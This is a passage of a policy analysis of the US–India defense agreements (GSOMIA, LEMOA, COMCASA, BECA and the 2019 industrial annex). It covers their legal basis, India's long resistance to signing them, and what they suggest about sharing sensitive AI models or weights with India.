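# The US–India defense agreements LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA as a model for sharing sensitive AI

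## What the agreements are and why American law requires them

Since 2002 the United States and India have signed five documents that govern how their armed forces and defense companies exchange supplies, equipment for secure communications, map data and classified information. American officials call these foundational agreements, the standard defense agreements that the United States asks its partners to sign before it shares such items. India signed the first in 2002 but resisted the next three for more than a decade, largely to protect its strategic autonomy, its policy of keeping its choices free of alliance obligations. Would these agreements protect sensitive artificial intelligence if the United States shared it with India?

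The answer depends partly on whether India receives an AI model's weights or only hosted access to the model. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. If India received the weights, it could also duplicate them. Under hosted access, the user works with the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the provider can end access by closing the account.

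Either kind of sharing may be subject to export controls, laws that require a government license before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. The State Department licenses military items on the United States Munitions List, which the President draws up under a federal statute. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

| Agreement | Signed | What it covers |
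|---|---|---|
| General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) | 2002 | How each government protects the other's classified military information |
| Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement (LEMOA) | August 29, 2016 | Supply, refueling and repair between the two militaries |
| Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement (COMCASA) | September 6, 2018 | Transfer and safeguarding of American encrypted communications equipment |
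| Industrial Security Annex (ISA) | 2019 | Exchange of classified information between private companies, as an addition to GSOMIA |
| Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA) | October 27, 2020 | Maps, imagery and other geospatial data |

LEMOA took effect on June 20, 2017, some time after it was signed, according to Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's catalogue entry, *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Logistics Exchange Memorandum Of Agreement*. COMCASA took effect the day it was signed and is valid for ten years, The Hindu reported at the time, so it will expire in September 2028 unless the two governments extend it.

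The names also vary between sources. The Congressional Research Service's *India-U.S.: Major Arms Transfers and Military Exercises* (2026) calls the agreements of 2016 to 2020 "enabling" accords, while India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025) lists the 2019 annex as the Industrial Security Agreement. The ten-year defense framework that the two defense ministers signed on October 31, 2025, is a separate document. The U.S. Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025) presents that framework as the defining document in the relationship, but the framework sets the overall direction of cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier accords still provide the legal basis for much of the exchange.

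### The promises a recipient has to make

Unlike most governments, the United States generally can't lend a friendly navy spare parts without first negotiating a treaty-like document. Two bodies of domestic law, one on arms and one on public money, create this requirement.

The law on arms is the Arms Export Control Act of 1968. Its section 3 now stands in the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, at 22 U.S.C. 2753, and the official contents list in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still shows it under that number. The government may not sell or lease a defense article or service to another country, or enter a cooperative project with it, until the President finds that doing so will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The recipient must also be eligible in other respects, and it must have agreed to do the following:

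- keep the item, and not transfer title or possession to anyone else without the President's consent;
- use it only for the purposes for which the United States furnished it, again unless the President consents;
- keep it secure, with "substantially the same degree of security protection" that the United States gives it.

The original act concentrated on onward transfer, and Congress added the limit on use and the duty of protection in 1973. Such promises need checking, and in 2009 India accepted a separate agreement on end-use monitoring, in which the United States checks that exported arms and technology are held and used as agreed.

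The section covers only cooperative projects and the defense articles and services that the US government itself sells or leases. A private company's AI model does not become a defense article merely because it is powerful.

Rosen and Jackson (2017), in *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship*, set out three lawful routes for transferring defense articles, including information. The US government can sell the item through the Foreign Military Sales program, a company can export it under a license, or the two governments can exchange it under an international agreement if a statute authorizes the exchange. The foundational agreements use the third route, and their main purpose is to let the two countries' forces deal with each other directly during exercises and operations.

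The United States can still refuse to share with India after the two countries sign an agreement. The Defense Security Cooperation University's *Introduction to Security Cooperation*, a Pentagon training text, tells officials to consider two questions before any transfer: whether access serves American interests, and whether the recipient can and will protect the item. An agreement commits India to protecting what it receives, but officials must still judge whether sharing is worthwhile and whether India's security is good enough in practice.

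### Why a commander cannot simply swap supplies

Spending law creates a separate obstacle. The US Constitution gives Congress control of public money, and the armed forces may spend their funds only on the purposes Congress intended. Rosen and Jackson trace this rule to 31 U.S.C. 1301(a), known as the purpose statute. They also cite the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated and sets penalties for those who do. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, ruled in 1984 that military operations have no general exemption.

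A US commander also needs statutory authority to accept goods or money from another government. Accepting them without that authority would give the armed forces more resources than Congress approved, which American lawyers call augmentation of appropriations.

If an American ship gave an Indian ship spare parts in exchange for food without an agreement under the logistics statute, supplying the parts would probably breach the Arms Export Control Act, and the food would be an improper addition to the Pentagon's budget. An agreement such as LEMOA solves both problems. It authorizes the exchange, and a related section, 10 U.S.C. 2346, lets the Pentagon credit foreign payments to the account that bore the cost.

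Rosen and Jackson allow exceptions to the prohibition for wartime and imminent humanitarian disasters, and they concede in a footnote that the purpose statute does not necessarily apply to transfers of property. They still advise commanders against relying on improvised arrangements, since a violation can bring criminal liability.

India could buy American arms before it signed the agreements, but their absence restricted what came with a purchase and what the two militaries could do together afterward. India had bought more than $8 billion of American defense equipment by the time Rosen and Jackson wrote, when COMCASA and BECA were still under negotiation. India also acquired American C-130J transport and P-8I patrol aircraft, though with commercial-grade communications in place of the secure American systems. The two navies exchanged fuel under a separate agreement. This record does not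 support the claim in *Customised Defence Agreements* (Paul, 2025) that arms trade and technology transfer were "virtually impossible" before the agreements.

### The statute behind each agreement

LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA each correspond to particular sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which deals with the armed forces. The section numbers Rosen and Jackson gave in 2017 are still current.

The legal authority for LEMOA is 10 U.S.C. 2341 to 2350, chiefly section 2342, which Hathaway and colleagues record as the basis of the Indian agreement itself. Section 2342 lets the Secretary of Defense agree to provide logistic support to another country's forces in return for reciprocal support. A country outside NATO, such as India, needs a designation first, and Congress must receive notice at least 30 days beforehand. Since 2018 the section has also barred the Secretary from using an agreement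 with one country to pass supplies to another that has not signed one, and has barred agreements from committing American forces to hostilities.

COMCASA's legal basis is less straightforward. Rosen and Jackson link agreements of its type to two sections of the U.S. Code. The first, 10 U.S.C. 2350f (*Procurement of Communications Support and Related Supplies and Services*), lets the Pentagon trade communications support of equal value with an "allied country". NATO members, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea qualify automatically, but the Secretary of Defense would have to designate India, with the Secretary of State's concurrence. The second, 10 U.S.C. 421 (govinfo, *Funds for foreign cryptologic support*), lets the Pentagon pay for arrangements with foreign countries on codes and encryption.

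An arrangement under section 2350f can last at most five years, yet COMCASA is valid for ten. Perhaps COMCASA rests mainly on section 421, or leaves any trade in communications support to shorter arrangements made under the agreement. Only the text of COMCASA would settle the question.

The statute that corresponds to BECA is 10 U.S.C. 454, *Exchange of mapping, charting, and geomatics data with foreign countries*. It allows the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces the Pentagon's maps and analyzes its imagery, to exchange data with a foreign country "pursuant to an agreement". Congress changed "geodetic" to "geomatics" in the statute in 2021, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

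Rosen and Jackson list no comparable section for GSOMIA, which is not one of the three agreements they analyze. GSOMIA's subject is closest to the third promise in the Arms Export Control Act, that the recipient will protect what it receives about as well as the United States does.

The statute requires an agreement before the United States can exchange logistics support or map data, but the specific requirement for a COMCASA-type document for encrypted equipment comes from Pentagon policy. The manual that Rosen and Jackson quote requires a buyer of secure American systems to sign either that document or another information-security agreement before delivery. An administration could revise this policy without going to Congress, though the promises in section 3 would still apply to a government sale.

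### Agreements that permit without obliging

Lawyers call LEMOA and BECA framework agreements, meaning that they set the terms on which two governments may deal with each other but don't oblige either to make any particular deal. Officials then make smaller arrangements under them, such as for a single exercise or a joint survey of uncharted waters. Rosen and Jackson describe COMCASA-type agreements as somewhat more prescriptive because they also cover technical standards and the handling of secret equipment. They still do not compel a country to buy the equipment.

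When the two governments signed LEMOA, their ministers stressed that logistical support would be neither automatic nor obligatory and that each case would need individual clearance, The Hindu reported. An Indian government statement, quoted in Governance Now's *Key takeaways from the Indo-US military logistics agreement*, also said the agreement did not oblige either side to carry out joint activity.

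The agreements do not oblige India to request anything or the United States to grant what India requests. Vikram Singh gave an example in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020). Before BECA, American officials had to go through a careful process to share satellite information about western China and Tibet. With BECA in place, the decision was still theirs, but they could make it in real time.

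Once a country receives shared material, though, it does take on duties. Rosen and Jackson expected BECA to follow the usual terms for map data, which bar commercial use and third-party transfer (passing shared material to another country, company or person). A similar framework for AI would not entitle India to a model, but it could restrict what India did with one it received.

### Reading agreements whose texts are confidential

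India and the United States have not published LEMOA, COMCASA or BECA. Hathaway and colleagues' database entry for LEMOA lists a cover memo. Public analysis therefore relies on what officials said when they signed, press briefings and the published agreements of other countries.

South Korea's are the most useful of these. Rosen and Jackson checked their account of communications agreements against the memorandum the Pentagon signed with South Korea's defense ministry in 2008, and their account of BECA against the South Korean version of 2010. They argue that American negotiators work from the same basic template each time because this speeds up review in Washington. The comparison is therefore reasonable for standard clauses, such as those on onward transfer or dispute settlement, but much less reliable for anything India negotiated specially. The Hindu's report on COMCASA quotes officials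 who described an India-specific agreement, and Paul counts both LEMOA and COMCASA as customized. South Korea also differs from India in being a treaty ally and in hosting American troops.

Rosen and Jackson's study remains the fullest public account of the American legal side. CNA, a nonprofit research organization, did the study under a US Navy contract and published it in February 2017. Rosen, a lawyer, had earlier negotiated map-data agreements for the Department of the Navy. He and Jackson read the relevant statutes and published agreements, spoke with American officials, collected objections from Indian policymakers, officers and analysts, and assessed those objections from what they call a US legal perspective. COMCASA and BECA were not yet final, so the study's statements about them are informed predictions.

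Anyone can check the paper's account of the statutes against the U.S. Code, where it holds up well. The paper's funding and authorship matter more for its conclusion that the agreements are "routine" and that Indian critics had mostly misread them, a judgment made by people who had worked on the American side of such negotiations.

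## How India's objections shaped the agreements

American negotiators offered India much the same texts they had offered other countries. By Rosen and Jackson's count, the United States had logistics agreements with 88 countries and map-data agreements with 57. Military officers usually settle such agreements. On the American side, a one-star officer can conclude a communications agreement and a three-star officer can conclude a map-data agreement. With India, cabinet ministers negotiated the agreements and heads of government discussed them. Rosen and Jackson regret this because it made routine documents look controversial.

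Even GSOMIA, the first agreement India signed, took 15 years to negotiate. Robert Gates, US defense secretary at the time, recalled in *Secretary of Defense Robert M. Gates Press Conference* (2010) that the United States put forward its standard communications text, the Communications Interoperability and Security Memorandum of Agreement (CISMOA), in 2002, the year India signed GSOMIA. A logistics proposal followed in June 2004, according to *Logistics Support Agreement* (Bishoyi, 2013). It was originally titled "Access and Cross-Servicing Agreement", but Indian politicians objected to the word "access", and it became the Logistics Support Agreement (LSA), which India did not sign for another twelve years.

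### Refusal under Manmohan Singh

The logistics proposal arrived just after Manmohan Singh became prime minister. His Congress-led coalition relied on the support of communist parties, known collectively as the Left. In June 2005 his defense minister, Pranab Mukherjee, signed a ten-year defense framework with the United States. An Indian diplomat told the US embassy that the Left's attack on Mukherjee was "more furious than expected", according to leaked American cables that The Hindu published.

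The Left worried most about bases, and the two communist parties contended that the LSA would give American forces unfettered access to Indian military facilities. US embassy staff spent much effort telling Indian officials that it would not. But in an April 2005 cable, the embassy noted that Indian airfields and ports had "tremendous potential" as cooperative security locations, sites where the United States stores equipment for use at short notice. The embassy had not raised the idea with India and called it political dynamite. The cable does not link this idea to the logistics agreement, but the critics were right that some American planners were interested in Indian bases.

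Singh's government was at first open to the LSA, and in March 2006 it agreed with President George W. Bush to finalize the text as soon as possible. Mukherjee, who became foreign minister later that year, told parliament that the agreement would not provide military facilities to American forces or commit either country to help the other in a war.

A. K. Antony, the next defense minister, held the post until 2014 and usually responded to the American proposals by delaying. A cabinet colleague told The Hindu that Antony had described his answer to the Americans as "We have not said no", but with many procedures to follow. He also refused outright at times. When Gates visited New Delhi, Antony told him that India would not sign the LSA, according to DNA's *India backs off from military pact with US*. In January 2010 Gates conceded that American officials had explained the benefits poorly, and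 he promised Singh concrete written examples. Shukla's *No defence agreements during Obama's visit* reports that Antony told Gates in Washington that September that India saw no benefit in any of the three agreements.

The wording of the texts was probably not the main obstacle. Mohan (2016), in *India-U.S. Defense Partnership*, wrote that New Delhi began rejecting LSA drafts that its own defense ministry had proposed and Washington was ready to sign. Mohan blamed Antony for this, and Singh for not overruling him. Mohan's account is a newspaper column by a supporter of the agreement, and it cites no documents. But it fits Bishoyi's earlier article, which said that as late as 2013 the government had not clearly objected to any provision.

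India's air force advised Antony against the communications and map-data agreements, although American diplomats believed that India's officers wanted the agreements and that civilians were blocking them. The diplomats may have been right about the navy. An air marshal told Shukla that the Americans were keen to operate with India, but that India saw no benefit in interoperability. A senior defense official quoted in *India Resists U.S. Export Agreement* (2011) admitted that India was giving up some capability by not signing CISMOA, but thought the government could use the issue as leverage in later talks on other matters.

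### Six objections and the American replies

Rosen and Jackson sort the Indian criticism into six objections, three strategic and three operational. Their replies draw mostly on the standard texts, so they are strong against claims about what an agreement legally requires but weaker against doubts about how the United States would behave.

The main objection was that the agreements would take away India's strategic autonomy by drawing it into an alliance. Rosen and Jackson answer that India would have no defense treaty with the United States, no American bases and no duty to join a war. They also point out that other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which grew out of states' refusal to join either Cold War bloc, had signed similar agreements and stayed on good terms with Washington.

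| Country | Military information | Logistics | Communications | Map data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | – | 2010 | – | 1977 |
| Malaysia | – | 2005 | – | – |
| Singapore | 1983 | 2011 | 1991 | – |
| South Africa | 1998 | 2001 | – | 2013 |
| India | 2002 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |

A dash means that Rosen and Jackson list no such agreement for that country.

The comparison shows that a non-aligned country can sign such agreements. But only Singapore's list includes a communications agreement, the type that Indian officers found most intrusive, so Indonesia and South Africa are poor precedents for COMCASA. Rosen and Jackson also treat the general lack of complaints from these countries as evidence that they kept their freedom of action, but do not examine how any of them used its agreements.

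The legal argument also does not address Antony's own reason for refusing. He told Dubey, in *American embrace*, that India did not want others to see it as an American military partner, and he warned that signing would antagonize old friends such as Russia. Bishoyi notes that India's objections had earlier held up an American logistics agreement with Sri Lanka for years, because India thought it would give American forces a foothold in the region.

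Critics also thought the exchange was one-sided because American warships would use Indian ports far more often than Indian warships would use American ones. Rosen and Jackson reply that each side would pay only what the other's own forces pay, and that the United States would supply most of the shared data at little or no cost to India. Bishoyi puts the savings at about $20 million each time India joined a war game on American soil. The savings are plausible, but neither work estimates what access to Indian ports is worth to the US Navy, so it is unclear which country gains more.

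The reply on arms sales is the least convincing. Rosen and Jackson say that the agreements require no purchases and that any effect on trade would be indirect. But Gates had told reporters in New Delhi that the agreements would allow defense trade "to expand significantly", and an embassy cable of October 2009 also recommended "nudging" India both to sign and to go ahead with military purchases. India would remain free not to buy, but the critics were right that arms sales were one American motive for the agreements.

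A more specific worry was that American communications equipment would expose the positions of Indian forces to Pakistan, which also buys American arms. Rosen and Jackson answer that the United States can separate its data feeds, so that two countries on the same system cannot see each other's information. Their source is one conversation with an unnamed former American defense official. Even if the official was right that Washington could keep Indian data from Pakistan, India also needed to know that Washington would do so.

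The same objection covered monitoring by the United States itself during a crisis between India and Pakistan. Rosen and Jackson say that India could suspend its data links. That would hide its forces, but it would also deprive them of the shared picture when they needed it. Such a crisis came in 2025, when India struck back after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. The United States took a neutral stance, according to Kapur's *From Strategic Convergence to Flexible Realism* (2026).

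India also objected to burdensome American procedures, which it had already experienced. In 2005 it agreed to buy Boeing aircraft for its leaders, and the United States later asked it to accept end-use monitoring of the aircraft's missile-protection equipment. Varadarajan (2011) describes a leaked cable from May 2008 in which an Indian foreign ministry official complained that Washington was reopening a settled deal with "intrusive" terms.

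Rosen and Jackson reply that monitoring would apply only when shared data entered an American-supplied system that was itself subject to arms controls, and that American law does not allow a waiver. The first point limits the burden on India, but the second only explains why Washington insists on it. The details were more negotiable than "no waiver" suggests. Rosen and Jackson cite P. K. Ghosh, a retired Indian naval officer, who says that India's 2009 monitoring agreement kept American inspectors away from Indian military bases.

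The last objection was that India did not really need the agreements, because the two militaries already managed with improvised arrangements. Much of the reply concerns the legal risk to American commanders, which is a problem for the United States rather than India. Rosen and Jackson are more persuasive when they give examples of what India was missing. Tracking Chinese submarines together, for instance, involves so much classified information that cooperation would stay limited without secure communications. They also mention an Indian request for help finding a missing aircraft, a search that direct links between the two forces could have made faster.

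### What India won

Narendra Modi's government, elected in 2014, reopened the talks. By January 2015 it had told the defense establishment to revive the logistics proposal, according to The Telegraph's *Revived* (2015). A senior official told the newspaper that India had asked the Americans to explain how the agreements would benefit it. Gates had promised Singh that explanation five years earlier. The two defense ministers announced an agreement in principle in April 2016, and LEMOA followed in August after "frantic last-minute negotiations", according to *After the Foundational Agreements* (White, 2021). White, a former Pentagon official, describes LEMOA as the old LSA "rebranded".

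The public evidence on LEMOA mostly supports that description. The new name replaced "support" with "exchange", which sounds more equal. Bishoyi had found in 2013 that either side could decline any request under the American proposal, so the need for India's consent to each request was not new. Defense Minister Manohar Parrikar promised that the United States would not station troops in India or use Indian soil to attack other countries, much the same assurance Mukherjee had given parliament years before.

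One provision may have gone further by letting each country review its permission when the other was conducting operations against a third country. Rosen and Jackson cite Philip Campose, a former vice chief of the Indian Army, as the source for this. If the text contains such a clause, it explicitly covers the case that worried critics most. India could have refused support in that case anyway, so the clause would have helped ministers defend the agreement more than it changed India's legal position.

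India's objections are more likely to have changed the substance of COMCASA than of LEMOA. An Indian air force official quoted in AINonline's *India Signs Defense Logistics Pact US* (2016) called LEMOA "not intrusive, unlike CISMOA", so India had more to object to in the communications text. When India signed COMCASA in 2018, defense ministry officials told Deccan Herald that they had added safeguards to the generic CISMOA text, including assurances on consent to data sharing and on uninterrupted access. Such assurances would limit what the United States could do, whereas LEMOA's consent rule restated a freedom India already had. The officials declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly the safeguards bind the United States.

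There is much less evidence of special terms in BECA. Both Paul and Banerji, in *A Contemporary Assessment of the Maritime Impact of the India-US Foundational Agreements*, single out LEMOA and COMCASA as customized for India. BECA kept its standard American title. Its text may still have been customized, but India had more reason to hurry when it signed.

### Why India signed

In June 2020, a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed Himalayan border, killed 20 Indian soldiers. India signed BECA four months later. Ben Schwartz, a former India director at the Pentagon, argued in CNA's *New Delhi Is Getting Serious About Its Defense Partnership with Washington* (2020) that the threat from China had changed India's calculation. Schwartz wrote that Indian leaders had previously treated each signature as a favor to Washington and had waited about a year between signatures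 to extract concessions. This time they signed a week before a US presidential election, when the outgoing administration might have had little left to offer in return.

The timing fits Schwartz's argument but does not prove it, because the diplomatic calendar could also explain the gaps. In 2018 the two countries began holding "2+2" meetings of their foreign and defense ministers. They signed COMCASA at the first, the industrial annex at the second and BECA at the third. Schwartz acknowledges that the organizers intended these meetings to force decisions.

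LEMOA and COMCASA predate the Galwan clash, but China had a more gradual influence on both. Singh's government had justified its caution partly by saying that closer defense ties with Washington would upset Beijing. Mohan wrote that Modi concluded this restraint had gained India little, since China continued to support Pakistan's military and to oppose India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear trade. Dubey's report on LEMOA also mentions Chinese submarines operating near Indian waters.

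Meanwhile, the consequences of refusing had grown more serious. In 2010 the air force could dismiss the absence of a few communications items from its new American transport aircraft. By 2018 India also wanted armed drones, and Deccan Herald reported that the United States had cited the lack of COMCASA as one reason for not supplying them.

The Left's decline made signing easier, but it explains only part of the change. The communist parties withdrew their support from Singh's government in July 2008 over a civil nuclear deal with the United States, and Antony still refused to sign in 2010. An American cable from 2009 reported that the government feared the opposition in general would accuse India of subordinating its foreign policy to Washington's. Congress leaders, by then in opposition, made a similar accusation in 2016 when Modi's government accepted LEMOA. Modi did not depend on the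 Left or on Congress, and he was willing to take the criticism.

### What to expect in a negotiation over AI

How long India took to sign depended mainly on whether its leaders wanted an agreement. The logistics proposal went unsigned for almost ten years under Singh, but Modi's government signed LEMOA about 19 months after reports that it had revived the talks. COMCASA took another two years, even though in April 2016 The Wire's *The India-US Defence Partnership Is Not Out of the Political Woods Yet* had found virtually no sticking points left in the text.

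A more recent negotiation suggests that the process is slow even with political will. The Pentagon announced in October 2023 that it intended to sign a reciprocal defense procurement agreement with India, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The two sides were still negotiating it in May 2026, Kapur writes. Relations had worsened over American tariffs and Washington's dealings with Pakistan, and the ministers had not held a 2+2 meeting since November 2023. An AI agreement that began from a standard American text would therefore probably take two or three years if both governments' leaders supported it, and could stall indefinitely without their support.

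India's past objections also give some idea of what it would ask for in an AI agreement. Its first demand would probably be continuity of supply. The United States cut off arms during India's wars with Pakistan in 1965 and 1971 and imposed sanctions after its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998, and India was already asking for assured access to AI models in 2026. India would probably also demand a veto over passing its data to other countries, and limits on where American inspectors could go. Washington could agree to an India-specific title without giving anything up.

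India's hardest demand to meet may be for a share in making the technology. Mukherjee told the American ambassador in 2005 that buying equipment did not have the same strategic significance as producing it together or receiving the technology behind it. By that standard, hosted access to an American model is a purchase, and India would probably press for joint development or for the model's weights.

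## GSOMIA and its industrial annex: rules for holding another country's secrets

LEMOA, COMCASA and BECA each deal with one kind of exchange. GSOMIA sets the general duty to protect classified information, and its Industrial Security Annex extends that duty to private companies. If the Pentagon gave India a secret report on a radar, GSOMIA would determine how Indian officials labeled it, who could read it and what India had to do if it went missing.

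Defense ministers Donald Rumsfeld and George Fernandes signed GSOMIA in Washington on January 17, 2002. Dawn's *US India move to resume arms transfers* described the signing as the first step toward new American arms deliveries to India. American officials had long worried about leaks. Paul writes that talks on selling India the F-5G fighter stopped in 1981 because they feared that details of its engines would reach the Soviet Union, and that India would use the technology in its nuclear and space programs. The two governments signed a memorandum on technology transfer in 1984, but Washington also wanted GSOMIA, which India resisted for another 18 years.

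GSOMIA requires both India and the United States to guard the secrets they receive from each other. Digvijay Singh, a junior foreign minister, told India's Parliament that the agreement provided for "mutual protection" of the military information the two sides exchanged.

GSOMIA is also easier to check than the three later agreements because its text is public. It appears in the UN Treaty Series as the United Nations' *No. 51120. United States of America and India* (2020). The procedural details here come from two similar agreements, and the US–India text may differ from both. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement between the United States of America and Japan* (2007) shows what Washington usually asks for. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of India*, signed in 2015, shows what India has been willing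 to accept. Where the two match, India's agreement with the United States probably has much the same rule.

### One document, from marking to destruction

Suppose the Pentagon wants to give India's Ministry of Defence that report on the radar. An American official first marks it Secret. When it arrives, Indian officials add the name of the country that provided it and the equivalent Indian classification level.

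India has four levels of classification (Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Restricted), while the United States has only the first three, according to Paul. The levels that share a name almost certainly correspond. Japan matches both American Secret and Indian Secret to its own *gokuhi* level, and both countries' Confidential to *hi*. Japan has no equivalent of Indian Restricted, so it agreed to protect that information one step higher, as *hi*, unless India advises otherwise. The United States has no equivalent either, and the safe solution would be to protect Indian Restricted information as Confidential.

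The rules cover spoken, visual and electronic information as well as paper documents, and they also cover information in the form of equipment or technology. Paul also lists technical specifications and models, though in 2002 "models" would have meant designs and mock-ups rather than AI.

The report then travels through government channels. A paper copy goes in two sealed envelopes, with the classification marked only on the inner one. The final reader signs a receipt, which goes back to the sender. An electronic copy needs encryption suited to its classification level, and the recipient's own authorities must accredit the computers that hold it. An Indian authority would therefore approve the Indian network that held American files.

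Even an Indian general would need a security clearance to read the report, as well as official duties that required the information. Security officials call this second condition "need to know", and rank is no substitute for either. India decides which of its officials receive clearance. Under the US–Japan agreement, the recipient must consider all available information about whether a person is trustworthy, but the provider has no part in the vetting. Before the handover, the recipient assures the provider that the person collecting the document has clearance and needs access, and American officials would have to rely on India's assurance.

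Both agreements require storage that only authorized people can reach, an official responsible for security at each government site, and a register of the people with access. Neither specifies safes, alarms or guards. The recipient may make only as many copies of a document as official purposes require, and each copy must carry the original markings. The recipient must destroy documents it no longer needs so thoroughly that nobody can reconstruct any part of them.

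The recipient also needs the provider's written approval before it passes the report to a government, company or person from a third country, or uses it for a new purpose. Under both agreements, however, the recipient government can release the report to a domestic contractor without asking again, as long as the contractor meets the security conditions and the work fits the original purpose. A provider that wanted to know which Indian companies saw its information would have to ask separately.

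If the recipient loses the report, or suspects it has, it must tell the provider immediately. It then investigates and tells the provider what it found and what it has done to prevent a repetition. The Government of Sweden's *Avtal mellan Konungariket Sveriges regering och Republiken Indiens regering* (2019), an agreement with India on classified defense information, defines a compromise to include any misuse, damage or unauthorized access.

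The country that lost the information investigates itself, which is the weak point of these rules. Neither Japanese agreement sets a penalty or lets the provider run its own inquiry, and Japan and India agreed to settle any dispute solely by talking, so a provider's real leverage is that it can refuse to share more.

### Where American and Indian practice differ

Parts of the two agreements are almost identical, but they differ on points that would matter a great deal to an American official deciding whether to trust India with something sensitive.

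| Question | United States–Japan (2007) | Japan–India (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| How well must the recipient protect the information? | About as well as the provider does | As well as it protects its own information at the same level |
| What if the recipient's law changes? | The agreed protection continues during talks, unless the provider approves otherwise | The agreed protection continues during talks, but only if it is consistent with the recipient's law |
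| Can the provider's security officials visit to see how protection works? | Yes, after consultation and at agreed places | No article provides for it |
| How long does the agreement last? | One year at a time, with automatic renewal | Five years, then until one side ends it |

If India guarded its own Secret papers less strictly than the United States does, it could satisfy the 2015 wording on protection and still fail the 2007 wording. The stricter 2007 wording matches the protection the Arms Export Control Act requires, so American negotiators had a strong reason to insist on it in 2002.

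It is harder to guess what India accepted on visits. The US–Japan agreement lets each country's security representatives visit the other to discuss procedures and watch them in operation, and obliges the host to help them judge whether protection is adequate. But the visits take place "on mutually agreed venues and in a mutually satisfactory manner", which gives the host considerable control. India could probably accept such a clause, but its own agreement with Japan provides only for visits by people who need access to the information itself.

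Either country can end these agreements on 90 days' notice. The duty to protect information already shared continues afterward, but neither agreement requires the recipient to return it. A provider that wanted its material returned or destroyed if relations broke down would need to negotiate an extra clause.

### What the 2019 annex added

By 2017 American arms companies wanted to build major weapons in India with private Indian partners. The Hans India (2017) reported that they were unsure about liability, intellectual property and industrial security procedures. Part of the problem was GSOMIA's coverage. Shukla (2021), in *India, US to block defence technology leakage from Indian private sector firms*, explains that GSOMIA applied to information that the Pentagon shared with India's defense ministry and that American firms shared with India's state-owned defense companies. It did not apply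 to classified exchanges with private Indian industry. (Shukla also describes GSOMIA as a confidential document, which the UN record contradicts.)

This gap became more serious when India adopted the "strategic partnership" procurement model, under which private Indian firms would manufacture weapons using foreign technology. The two governments signed the Industrial Security Annex in December 2019 to close the gap. Their joint statement, quoted in SP's ShowNews' *India-US 2+2 Dialogue*, said the annex would help the two countries' defense industries exchange classified military information.

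The contractor articles in the two Japanese agreements are the best public guide to how a private firm qualifies. Before releasing anything to a company, the recipient government has to:

- establish that the company and its site are capable of protecting the information;
- make sure that every employee who needs access has a security clearance, on the same terms as an official;
- see that the site has a register of those employees and someone responsible for security;
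- inspect the site at the start and periodically afterward.

The same conditions apply to subcontractors. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, could not send classified drawings to a small supplier that had no clearance.

An American company that shared secrets with an Indian firm under such rules would therefore depend on the Indian government to vouch for the firm. Each country has a Designated Security Authority for this work. In 2021 India's was Anurag Bajpai, a defense ministry official, and his American counterpart was David Paul Bagnati. The contractor articles do not give the American company a right to inspect the Indian site, though it could ask for that right in its commercial contract.

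Government assurances matter more when a company owns the secret, because a leak might mean losing the product on which its business depends. The US–Japan agreement requires the recipient to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets, but only in accordance with the recipient's own law, and it provides no compensation for a company whose secret leaks. GMA News, a Philippine outlet, reported on a GSOMIA with a stronger rule. The recipient needs the owner's written permission before using or disclosing information in a way that conflicts with the owner's rights. That rule would be better for owners because the two governments could not approve such uses without them.

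Like the arms companies of 2017, American AI developers are private owners whose Indian partners would often be private too. The annex would provide a way to vet those partners, but it applies only to classified military information, and a company's model weights probably would not count.

### Slow progress since the signing

The two governments intended to meet in 2020 to discuss how to carry out the annex. The next public step was a five-day summit in New Delhi that ended on October 1, 2021, almost two years after they signed the annex. The Hindu reported that the summit's purpose was to develop a protocol for exchanging classified information between the two defense industries. The annex had created a legal basis for those exchanges, but officials were still working out the procedures.

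At the week-long summit, India and the US agreed in principle to set up an Indo-US Industrial Security Joint Working Group, which would meet regularly to align their policies. Grevatt reports in *India, US to form industrial working group* that the group would also support a "roadmap" for implementing the annex. The security authorities also visited several Indian defense companies.

Evidence of later progress is limited. The U.S. Department of War's fact sheet on the ten-year framework of October 2025 listed "strengthening protection of classified information" among the measures the two countries should take, but did not mention a finished system. When the two defense ministers met in the Philippines a year later, they discussed military technology, information-sharing and co-production, according to Business Standard's *Rajnath Singh, Pete Hegseth review 10-year India-US defence framework*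 (2026). Neither government appears to have named an Indian company that holds clearance under the annex.

The most likely candidate is Tata Advanced Systems, a private Indian firm. IANS's *US Ambassador calls Javelin co-production a key milestone in India-US defence partnership* (September 2026) reported that Tata would work with Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to produce complete Javelin anti-tank missiles. Washington had wanted the annex for this kind of project, but the project does not prove that the annex is in use. The American firms could give Tata unclassified technical data under export licenses and keep the classified work in the United States.

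Projects with state-owned companies don't need the annex in the same way. In June 2023 General Electric's aerospace business signed a memorandum with state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics Limited to make 99 fighter engines in India. Paul reports that the plan involved transferring 80 percent of the technology. According to Shukla, GSOMIA already applied to any classified information in such a deal.

The United States can also use a narrower agreement that covers a single system. DSCA's *Sample Text for a Program-Specific Security Agreement*, a template from the Pentagon agency that runs government arms sales, sets out how a buyer will protect classified information about that system. The Pentagon and the buyer's defense ministry attach the agreement to a particular sale, and its security terms override the sale contract's if the two conflict. Such an agreement for one AI system might be quicker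 to conclude than a general one, since the two sides would only have to settle who could use the system and where. But it would still depend on a government sale, and most AI companies sell access themselves.

### Checking what India has bought

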